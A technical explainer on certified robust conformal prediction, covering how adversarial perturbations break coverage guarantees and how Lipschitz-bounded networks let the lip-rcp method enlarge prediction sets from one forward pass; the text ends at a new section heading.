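# Certified robust prediction sets from Lipschitz-bounded networks

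## What a robust prediction set promises

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of labels. Most classifiers return a single label, so the user cannot dependably tell a reliable answer from a guess. Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns a classifier's output into a prediction set, which is a list of labels that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance, often 90%. It works with any trained classifier and requires very few assumptions about the data.

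Conformal prediction's few assumptions fail when somebody tampers with the input. Neural networks are sensitive to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, often too small to see, that an attacker has designed to cause an error. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the prediction sets so that they still contain the correct answer with the chosen probability after any change up to a stated size. Methods for doing this differ in how much computation they need and how much they enlarge the sets. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called lip-rcp, which relies on a known limit to how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, called the network's Lipschitz constant.

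### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes in several versions. The most widely used is split conformal prediction, which takes a finished classifier and adds one calibration step:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use about 500 in their introductory example.
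2. Choose a non-conformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when label y fits input x badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the network assigns to y.
3. Compute the score of every calibration example with its true label and sort the n results. The calibration threshold q is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up.
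4. For a new input x, return every label whose score is at most q. In symbols, C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 18, so q is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores. If the three largest scores are 0.66, 0.74 and 0.93, then q is 0.74, and the prediction set includes every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.26. For a new photograph, the network assigns 0.55 to cat, 0.30 to dog, 0.12 to fox and 0.03 to wolf. The scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.97, so the prediction set is {cat, dog}. If the animal is a dog, the set contains the correct label even though the network's top guess was cat.

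Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, and the theorem behind the procedure, due to Vovk and co-authors, puts it at 1 − α or more:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The theorem assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) formally defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the theorem does not require independence, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The theorem also does not depend on the classifier's accuracy or the shape of the data distribution.

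The guarantee follows from a counting argument. The classifier and the score function were fixed before anyone looked at the calibration data, so if the 20 examples are exchangeable, their scores are too. Leaving ties aside, the new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set misses the true label only when that score exceeds the 18th smallest calibration score. It then ranks 19th or 20th, which happens with probability 2/20, the 10% that the user allowed. The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new example itself. Without it, the guarantee would be slightly off. A threshold at the 17th score, for instance, would include the true label with probability 17/20, or 85%.

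By the same count, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1) when there are no ties, so ordinary sets overshoot the target by at most 1/(n+1) on clean data. The calibration set must also be large enough that α is at least 1/(n+1). With eight calibration points and a 90% target, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight.

The coverage guarantee therefore holds for any score, but the prediction sets are useful only if the score is good. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of scores that are random noise. The procedure still reaches its coverage, by returning a random collection of labels large enough to contain the true one often enough. A good score gives small sets on easy inputs and large ones on hard inputs. Conformal methods, including the robust versions, differ almost entirely in the score they use.

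### How an attack breaks the guarantee

The counting argument assumes that the new score is one of 20 interchangeable numbers. An attacker breaks this assumption by raising the true label's score on the test input alone. In the example above, the dog's score on the clean photograph is 0.70, which ranks 18th. If an attacker alters the pixels so that the network gives 0.58 to cat, 0.22 to dog, 0.17 to fox and 0.03 to wolf, the dog's score rises to 0.78, its rank becomes 19, and the true label drops out of the set. If the attacker can do this to most photographs, the true label's score will rank 19th or 20th more than one time in ten.

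Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured how far an attack lowers coverage. They used ResNet-110, a common image classifier, trained on clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The score was one minus the predicted probability, and the target coverage was 90%. They split 10,000 unseen images at random into calibration and test halves, repeated the split 50 times, and attacked every test image with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error. With perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.125, average coverage fell to 27.27%.

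The perturbations were tiny. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 0.125 spread evenly over the image changes each number by about 0.002, less than one step of an ordinary 256-level display. Coverage in the same study was little better on larger problems, at 29.24% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 38.02% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and was attacked with perturbations twice as long.

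One repair is to attack the calibration data as well, so that the calibration and test scores match again. Qian and Xing (2025) analysed this idea in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. Coverage under attack rises with the strength of the calibration attack, and when the calibration and test attacks are equally strong, the scores are exchangeable again. A fixed calibration attack also keeps coverage near its target over a range of test attacks. In their experiments, they counted coverage from 88% to 92% as close enough.

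Calibrating on attacked inputs is useful when the defender has a fair idea of which attack to expect. It does not guarantee coverage against an unknown attacker, because the calibration and test inputs are exchangeable only if the attacker perturbs test inputs as the defender perturbed the calibration inputs. A more effective search for perturbations of the same size would raise the test scores further and leave the threshold too low. Qian and Xing used a single-step method for their test-time attacks, so their experiments do not test this case.

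### Threat model and robust coverage

A guarantee against every attack has to begin with a limit on what attacks can do, because an attacker who may replace the photograph altogether can defeat any classifier. That limit is the threat model. The usual one is a ball around the clean input x:

B_ε(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

Here ε is the perturbation radius, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The true label is the label of the clean input, since a change this small is assumed not to alter what the image shows.

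A radius is meaningful only if its norm is stated. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that the method of Gendler and colleagues, which certifies against ℓ2 perturbations, missed its target coverage under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255. An ℓ∞ change of that size on a 32 × 32 colour image can have an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, some fourteen times the radius that Gendler and colleagues used on the same dataset.

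The perturbation ball is defined differently for other types of data. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, also treat binary data, with separate limits on how many bits the attacker may delete and how many they may add. They distinguish evasion, where the attacker alters the test input, from poisoning, where the attacker alters the calibration data and so corrupts the threshold. What follows concerns only evasion, with clean calibration data.

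With a ball in place, the definition of robust coverage changes the ordinary one in a single spot. Let X be the clean test input and X′ the input that the classifier receives. A set-valued rule C has robust coverage at radius ε if

P(Y ∈ C(X′)) ≥ 1 − α for every X′ that always lies within ε of X.

The guarantee holds for every allowed perturbation, even if the attacker knows the network, the threshold and the true label, and uses an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, explains that the field insists on this because testing against known attacks gives no information about untested ones, and because defences without a proof have repeatedly failed once somebody improved the attack.

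### Why a bound on the score is enough

The defender sees only the received input x′. The clean input x is unknown, and so is its score. What the defender does know is that x lies somewhere within ε of x′. This suggests giving each label the benefit of the doubt, by asking how low its score could have been anywhere in that neighbourhood. A conservative score s⁻ is any function that stays at or below this minimum:

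s⁻(x′, y) ≤ s(z, y) for every z within ε of x′.

The robust prediction set keeps the old threshold q and compares the conservative score with it:

C_ε(x′) = {y : s⁻(x′, y) ≤ q}.

The proof that this set has robust coverage takes a few lines. Let y be the true label, and suppose that the ordinary set at the clean input contains it, so that s(x, y) ≤ q. The received input lies within ε of the clean one, and distance is symmetric, so the clean input lies within ε of the received one. The conservative score at x′ is a lower bound over a neighbourhood that includes x. Hence

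s⁻(x′, y) ≤ s(x, y) ≤ q,

and the robust set at x′ contains y. The robust set therefore covers the true label whenever the ordinary set would have covered it on the clean input. By the ordinary theorem, that happens with probability at least 1 − α.

In the running example, suppose someone can prove that no permitted attack moves any score by more than 0.10. The defender subtracts 0.10 from the scores of the attacked photograph and gets 0.32 for cat, 0.68 for dog, 0.73 for fox and 0.87 for wolf. With the threshold still at 0.74, the robust set is {cat, dog, fox}. The correction restores dog but also adds fox, which was in neither earlier set. Gendler and colleagues, who first posed the problem, instead raised the threshold by the largest increase in score an attack could cause. When the correction is the same for all inputs, the two methods give identical sets.

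The argument assumes exchangeability only for clean data, where it is plausible, and assumes nothing about the attacker's method. It does assume that distance is symmetric. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) handles asymmetric cases with an "inverted ball", the smallest region around the received input that is certain to contain the clean one. The inverted ball has the same shape as the original ball for the ℓ2 norm, but the two can differ for binary data. For example, if an attacker may delete three bits and add one, the inverted ball must allow for restoring three and removing one.

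### What the average leaves out

Coverage of 90% is an average over inputs, called marginal coverage. Suppose ten classes are equally common. A rule that always covers nine of them and never covers the tenth has 90% coverage and so satisfies the theorem. Real scores have milder versions of this fault. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score used above, one minus the predicted probability, gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. An alternative score adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked at or above y, which makes coverage more even but generally produces larger sets.

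The stronger property, 90% coverage at each individual input, is called conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that, for continuous data such as images, no procedure that works for every distribution can guarantee it and still return informative sets. Coverage for each class is attainable by computing a separate threshold per class, but each class then needs its own calibration data. A 90% target requires at least nine examples per class, or 9,000 labelled images for ImageNet, and a sensible number would be much higher.

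The average also runs over the draw of the calibration data, which a user makes only once. The true coverage varies around the target from one calibration set to another, and for well-behaved scores it follows a Beta distribution. With 19 calibration points and α = 0.1, true coverage falls below 80% in roughly one draw in twelve. With 500 points, its standard deviation is only about 1.3 percentage points, so more calibration data can solve this problem.

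Robust sets inherit all of this because the proof applies to each input separately. If the ordinary set contains the true label for a clean input, the robust set contains it for the attacked version. For each class, the robust sets' coverage under attack is therefore at least as high as the ordinary sets' coverage without an attack. If the ordinary sets cover a class poorly, the robust sets are not guaranteed to cover it better.

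Gendler and colleagues explicitly state two assumptions that the guarantee depends on but the proof does not establish. The clean test inputs must be exchangeable with the calibration data, and the attack must stay within the stated radius. A hospital that calibrates on images from one scanner and deploys on another may lose coverage even without an attack.

A robust prediction set uses labelled calibration data, so its guarantee concerns the true label, though only on average. The more familiar robustness certificate for a single prediction establishes only that the predicted label stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of the input. As Brau and colleagues stress, this shows that the prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be confidently wrong.

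### Bounding the score

Robust coverage alone is easy to get. A rule that returns all thousand ImageNet labels has it at any radius, and so does one whose conservative score always equals minus infinity. The difficulty is finding a lower bound close to the score's true minimum over the perturbation ball, because a loose bound can add labels that the exact minimum would exclude. Computing the exact minimum is usually intractable, since it requires minimizing a score that depends on a neural network over a ball in thousands of dimensions.

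Certified methods therefore share the proof above and differ, with few exceptions, in how they bound the score. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to detecting network attacks, reviews six of them and finds that each one limits how far an attacker can shift the score. Randomized smoothing does this by averaging over noisy copies of the input, and formal verification does it by tracking guaranteed ranges through the network's layers. The 2025 method of Zargarbashi and co-authors is a partial exception, since it bounds the loss of coverage directly instead of bounding individual scores. A good method gives small sets at the target coverage with little computation, but these aims conflict because tighter bounds tend to require more computation.

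Lipschitz-bounded networks offer a way to get the bound almost for nothing. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − z‖ for all inputs x and z.

Brau and colleagues describe L as the network's worst-case gain, the most it can amplify a change in its input. The inequality holds for every pair of inputs, including untested ones. Any number larger than L also satisfies it, so an overestimate is still valid but gives a weaker bound. In a classifier, the definition applies to the logits, the vector of class scores that the network computes. It cannot apply to the final label, because the label jumps from one class to another.

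An attack of length 0.125 can move the logits by at most 0.125 when L = 1, but could move them by as much as 5 when L = 40. Likewise, if a non-conformity score has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, the attack can raise it by at most 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10, the allowance that put the dog back in the set.

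## Building a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant

The defender has to supply a value for L. If it is below the network's true Lipschitz constant, the coverage guarantee fails, and if it is far above, the prediction sets include too many labels. The practical way to get a tight, certified bound is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known.

### Why an ordinary trained network will not do

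Most standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after training. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so every known algorithm can take impossibly long on large networks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out that this result applies even to networks with two layers.

An upper bound is much easier to get. A network is a chain of layers, so it can amplify a change by at most the product of what its layers can:

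Lip(f_K ∘ … ∘ f_1) ≤ Lip(f_1) × … × Lip(f_K),

where Lip(f) is the smallest valid constant for f. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Its constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Between the linear layers sit activation functions, which are simple nonlinear steps with constants mostly close to 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give exactly 1 for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth alternative.

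With ten linear layers of spectral norm 2 and ReLU between them, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Under this bound, an attack of length 0.125 could move the logits by up to 128. In an ordinary network, the gap between the top two logits may be around 10, so correcting for a shift of 128 would add nearly every label to the prediction set.

The product is usually far larger than the true constant because the layers rarely all stretch the same change in the input by their maximum amounts. Suppose that the odd-numbered layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even-numbered layers do the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 2, but each consecutive pair cancels out. Without activations, a ten-layer chain has a true constant of 1 and a bound of 1,024. Residual blocks, which add their input back to their output as x + φ(x), have a similar problem. The general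 bound for such a block is 1 + Lip(φ), so ten blocks whose branches have a constant of 1 also give a bound of 1,024. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which extended fast certification to ImageNet, found these bounds loose for conventional residual networks and used a redesigned block instead.

Luo and colleagues review several families of sharper estimators, including convex relaxations and relaxed integer programming, which account for how layers interact but need more computation. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) considers only inputs in a given region and works forward layer by layer, using the range each neuron can reach to tighten the estimate. A local constant is enough to bound a score over one perturbation ball, but the defender would have to recompute it for every input and so would lose most of the speed that makes the Lipschitz approach attractive.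 Massena and colleagues consider current estimates for whole networks very loose, and note that a tight one would let lip-rcp work with any classifier.

Even a perfect estimate of an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant would not help much, because the true constant is often large. Brau and colleagues plotted how the margin, the true label's logit minus the highest other logit, changes around one CIFAR-10 image. For a ResNet-56, a conventional image classifier, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. That is an average slope of about 146, so the margin's Lipschitz constant must be at least that large. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the prediction was provably stable up to a distance of about 0.24.

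### Layers that never amplify a change

A 1-Lipschitz network is built entirely from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. By the product rule, the whole network's constant is then also at most 1, whatever its depth.

For a linear layer, the simplest method is spectral normalization, which divides W by its spectral norm. This takes little compute, but it limits only the largest stretch. In the alternating example, normalization would halve every weight, so each layer would leave one coordinate unchanged and shrink the other to a quarter. After ten layers, both coordinates would have shrunk by a factor of 1,024. The bound of 1 would be valid, but the logits would barely respond to the input, and the training gradients would shrink as well.

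Orthogonal weights make the product bound tight. The singular values of a matrix are its stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and in an orthogonal matrix they all equal 1. An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every change to its input, so a chain of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector built from 1-Lipschitz layers, keeps all singular values close to 1 for this reason.

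Keeping a layer orthogonal takes extra computation during training and reduces its number of free parameters. An n × n orthogonal matrix has n(n−1)/2 free parameters instead of n². A layer with fewer outputs than inputs also cannot preserve the length of every input vector, because it maps some directions to zero.

A common way to make a matrix orthogonal is Björck's iteration:

W ← W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

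Each step replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes about 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. The procedure uses only matrix multiplications, so gradients can pass through it during training.

Convolutions, which slide a small kernel across an image, are harder because an orthogonal kernel matrix does not make the whole sliding operation orthogonal. In most of its layers, *LipSSD* reshapes the kernel into a matrix, orthogonalizes it with Björck's iteration and then applies a correcting factor. This keeps the constant at or below 1. Where that method does not fit, *LipSSD* uses adaptive orthogonal convolution, a construction by Boissin and co-authors that combines two kinds of orthogonalized kernel. Massena and colleagues took their constrained layers from the Boissin group's software library.

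### Activations, shortcuts and the last layer

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz but discards information. If a negative number changes from −2 to −1, the output remains zero, so ReLU loses some of the length that the orthogonal layer preserved. GroupSort divides the numbers into small groups and sorts each group. GroupSort2, which uses pairs, turns (−2, 5) into (5, −2), keeping both values and the length. However, GroupSort needs a sorting step, and the number of channels must be divisible by the group size.

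The choice of activation function affects what a network can represent. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and co-authors that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar Lipschitz function, although the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm, not the ℓ2 norm common in certification. Norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent the absolute value function without reducing the gradient norm. A later proof showed that residual connections remove this limitation for 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with a single output.

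A residual connection can keep its Lipschitz constant at or below 1 by averaging its two terms instead of adding them. The block (1 − a)x + aφ(x), with a between 0 and 1 and a 1-Lipschitz branch φ, has a constant of at most (1 − a) + a = 1, and a can be learned during training. The ImageNet model of Massena and colleagues uses learned mixing with the same limit. However, the two terms can partly cancel, which lowers the true constant below 1 and makes the bound looser.

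Pooling also affects the Lipschitz constant. Averaging each channel over a 7 × 7 window has a constant of only 1/7, so most of the permitted variation goes unused unless a later step rescales the output. Taking the Euclidean norm of each channel's values instead has a constant of exactly 1.

In the last layer, Massena and colleagues require each logit separately to be 1-Lipschitz. For a linear layer, this means that every row of the weight matrix has length at most 1. This is weaker than requiring the whole logit vector to be 1-Lipschitz. If all thousand rows for ImageNet pointed in the same direction, the vector could move by √1,000, or about 32, times the input change, although no single logit would move by more than the input did. The weaker requirement leaves the classifier more freedom and is sufficient for a conformal score that uses one logit at a time. However, it gives a looser bound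 on the difference between two logits, which can change by up to twice the input change, compared with √2 times when the whole vector is 1-Lipschitz.

### How training keeps the constraint

The easiest way to impose a limit is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the network exceeds it. This works with existing architectures, but a penalty only discourages violations, so the requested limit cannot support a coverage guarantee. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, a network trained this way exceeded its requested limit on 25% of sampled image pairs from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on 95% of pairs from CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the average amplification was 2.5 times the requested maximum. Increasing the penalty weight a hundredfold reduced accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST and 11 points on CIFAR-10.

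Reparameterization enforces a strict limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant. The layer stores an unconstrained matrix θ and computes its weights from θ with a formula whose output always satisfies the limit. Examples are Björck's iteration and exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal because θ − θᵀ is antisymmetric. Training updates θ in the usual way, but every layer has to run the formula at every step, and gradients have to pass through it.

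Once training ends, the defender can compute the weights one last time and store them as an ordinary matrix or kernel. The exported network then runs exactly like an unconstrained one of the same shape. Massena and colleagues note that most schemes allow this, but Brau and colleagues list exceptions. Skew orthogonal convolution must evaluate a truncated series for every input, and layers that work in the frequency domain need a Fourier transform and its inverse each time.

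Another option is to build the constraint into the optimizer, so that each update moves the weights from one orthogonal matrix to another. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. An exact update requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. But the updates in large networks are small enough that a few terms of a power series are accurate enough, and these add at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors still accumulate, so the algorithm replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (a full pass through the training data).

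This method works on matrices, not convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore drops convolutions and alternates orthogonal matrices with shifts of some channels.

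### Training for margins

A known Lipschitz constant certifies only a small radius if the logits lie close together. Dividing all the logits of a 1-Lipschitz network by 1,000 leaves it 1-Lipschitz and changes none of its predictions, on clean or attacked images, but a defender who still uses L = 1 can then certify each prediction only within a thousandth of the original radius. Because accuracy does not depend on the scale of the logits, the training loss must reward large margins as well as correct predictions.

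Massena and colleagues use losses from the hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein family, which Serrurier and co-authors introduced in 2021. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a 1-Lipschitz function f whose sign gives the prediction, the loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

(1 − w) · [mean of f over class −1, minus mean of f over class +1] + w · mean of max(0, m − y f(x)).

Minimizing the first term, called the Kantorovich–Rubinstein term, pushes the average outputs of the two classes as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows. The largest achievable separation equals the Wasserstein distance between the classes, which is the average distance one would have to move the images of one class to reproduce the distribution of the other. Because this term depends only on averages, it can leave many images misclassified. The hinge term corrects that by penalizing every image whose signed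 output y f(x) is below a chosen margin m.

The value of m sets a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A 1-Lipschitz function can reach +m on one image and −m on another only if the two are at least 2m apart. A larger m protects well-separated images more, but more pairs are then too close together for the function to reach both values, and training may reduce accuracy on the hard images to improve margins on the easy ones.

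Many other Lipschitz networks are trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, after subtracting an offset from the true label's logit and dividing all logits by a temperature t. The offset means that the true label's original logit must exceed the others by more than that amount. Once an image's margin is several times t, widening it further barely lowers the loss. A small t therefore focuses training on difficult images, while a large t makes training continue to widen margins on images the network already classifies correctly.

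Dividing the logits by t has the same effect as dividing L by t. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) used this equivalence in *LiST* to measure the trade-off directly. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different fixed values of L and an otherwise ordinary cross-entropy loss. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted class provably stays the same within the stated radius.

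| Network (Chiron and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| Unconstrained | 93.0% | none | 0.3% |

L = 4 beats L = 1, the tightest limit, in every column, because minimizing the loss at L = 1 requires wider margins than most images allow. Above L = 4, clean accuracy rises slowly while certified accuracy falls sharply. At L = 128, the network still classifies a third of the images correctly under attacks of length 0.5, but the certificate covers almost none at a radius of 0.14. The network is probably more robust than its certificate indicates, but a prediction set has to rely on the certificate.

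LiST adjusts L after each epoch until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, L settles near 35, giving 86.6% clean and 34.5% certified accuracy. Changing the offset also shifts the balance between the two, and an offset of 3 gives 76.9% clean and 63.1% certified accuracy.

For lip-rcp, Massena and colleagues set the margin to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 0.3 on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. They trained the networks for 130, 220 and 80 epochs respectively. The loss used a temperature of 5 and a weight of 0.975 on all three datasets; their software applies the weight to the hinge part. This temperature is specific to the loss and is not comparable with t above. They used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001.

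The constraint added 9.6% to the running time of the TinyImageNet model, compared with an identical unconstrained network. In a small test with two convolutional layers and random data, the overhead was 20.3% with batches of 1,024 images and 10.3% with batches of 2,048. The extra work depends only on the weights, so doubling the batch size roughly halves the overhead.

### Accuracy compared with unconstrained networks

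On CIFAR-10, the best Lipschitz networks nearly match unconstrained networks in clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for a LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters, within half a point of the unconstrained ResNet-18 in the table. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. This result required a much larger network and extra training images from a generative model. Without the extra images, a version with 256 million parameters reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255.

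Training data appears to be a bottleneck. When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, quadrupling the model's size raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, further gains soon require very large training sets.

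ImageNet remains much harder. The largest LipNeXt model, with two billion parameters, has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The same design trained for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50, a 2015 design with about 25 million parameters, reaches roughly 76% clean accuracy. Much of the benefit of a larger model is in clean accuracy. An earlier model with 86 million parameters, which unlike LipNeXt used generated images, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

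The networks in the lip-rcp experiments are smaller and less accurate than LipNeXt. One CIFAR-10 model that Massena and colleagues tested had 72.6% accuracy. Lower accuracy tends to make the prediction sets larger, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

### The difficulty with attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, do not fit this construction. They split the input into pieces called tokens, and their central component, self-attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products between pairs of tokens, so a small change to the input can alter them more when the token values are larger. As a result, no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

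An attention layer has a Lipschitz constant if the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, but the available bounds are very large. For n tokens and inputs of norm at most δ, Luo and colleagues quote a bound that grows roughly in proportion to δ²√n. With 196 tokens, δ = 10 and weight norms of 1, it is about 4,850 for a single attention layer. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, is also a problem. It divides by the spread of the values, so its amplification grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

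One remedy is to compute attention weights from squared distances between tokens instead of dot products. This makes attention Lipschitz, although the Lipschitz constant grows with the number of tokens. *CertViT* (2023) converts pre-trained image transformers to this form of attention, then reduces their Lipschitz bounds while trying to maintain accuracy. LipsFormer, an earlier design, uses scaled cosine similarity and replaces layer normalization with centring.

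Other designs use no attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) certifies a variant of ShiftViT, a transformer-like network that shifts channels to exchange information between image regions. LipNeXt also uses shifts this way. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. A defender who wants small robust sets today therefore has to give up standard attention.

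### Checks before relying on the constant

The easiest mistake to make is overlooking input normalization. Image pipelines usually subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the network receives the image. The division changes distances between images, though the subtraction does not. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the pipeline divides by 0.25, an attack of length 0.125 on the original image has length 0.5 when it reaches the network. The logits of a 1-Lipschitz network can then change by 0.5, four times what the defender would expect from L = 1 and ε = 0.125.

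The defender can either treat the division as part of the network, with L = 4 and ε = 0.125, or measure the attack after normalization, with L = 1 and ε = 0.5. Both give the correct allowance of 0.5. Without either adjustment, the guarantee would cover only attacks of length up to 0.031 on the original pixels. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one determines the constant, so dividing by 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25 gives L = 1/0.20 = 5.

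The next step is to check that the weights satisfy their constraint. Spectral normalization usually estimates the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. No vector can stretch by more than the norm, so stopping early underestimates it, and dividing the weights by that estimate leaves the layer with a constant above 1. An error of 1% in each of 50 layers allows a total constant of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

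Björck's iteration is less sensitive to early stopping. Each step maps a singular value σ of the weight matrix to σ(3 − σ²)/2, which lies between −1 and 1 for any σ between 0 and 2. Stopping early therefore keeps a dense layer's amplification at or below 1, so the guarantee still holds, although the bound is less tight.

Lip-rcp accepts any valid L, so a network that misses its target bound can still be used. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), which tests six methods with ten target bounds, reports one trained network with a target of 77.4264 and a final certified bound of 77.6014, which is 0.23% higher. Only the final bound is safe to use. The defender should recompute the norms of the exported weights with a method that errs upwards, such as the Gram iteration that Brau and colleagues recommend, and use their product as L. The defender can also compare outputs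 for random pairs of images, since one pair that exceeds the bound disproves it, though no number of compliant pairs can confirm it.

Finally, the theorems apply to real numbers, but computers round them. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and co-authors used formal proof software to examine a published certification program and found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Low-precision formats increase the risk. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which can round each number by up to about 0.4%, so the exported weights may no longer be exactly orthogonal. Computing the norms in double precision and rounding L up slightly, for instance from 1 to 1.01, guards against small errors of this kind but makes the correction 1% larger.

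## Computing the sets from one forward pass

With a certified Lipschitz constant, the defender can correct an ordinary prediction set by a fixed amount, and the network still runs only once per image. The number of extra labels the correction adds depends on the non-conformity score and on how tightly the defender bounds that score.

### The lip-rcp procedure

The network f turns an input x into logits, and a score function ψ turns those logits and a label y into a score, s(x, y) = ψ(f(x), y). Let L_n be the Lipschitz constant of the network and L_s that of ψ. As with the layers of a network, the two constants multiply:

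|s(x, y) − s(z, y)| ≤ L_n · L_s · ε for any x and z at most ε apart.

The lip-rcp method of Massena and colleagues subtracts this amount from every score of the received input:

1. Find a certified L_n for the network and the constant L_s for the score. Measure ε in the same norm as L_n.
2. Compute the calibration threshold q as in ordinary conformal prediction.
3. Run the received input x′ through the network once and compute s(x′, y) for every label y.
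4. Return C_ε(x′) = {y : s(x′, y) − L_n·L_s·ε ≤ q}.

The subtracted score can never exceed the score of the clean input, so it is a conservative score and the earlier coverage proof applies.

The correction is the same for every image and every label, so it takes almost no computation. An image around which the logits barely change therefore gets as large a correction as one around which they change a lot.

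The formula above gives a bound only if the score function has a finite L_s, and some common scores do not. One example is the score that adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked at or above y. An arbitrarily small change in the logits can move another label above y and add its whole probability to the sum, so this score has no finite L_s.

### Correcting the threshold instead

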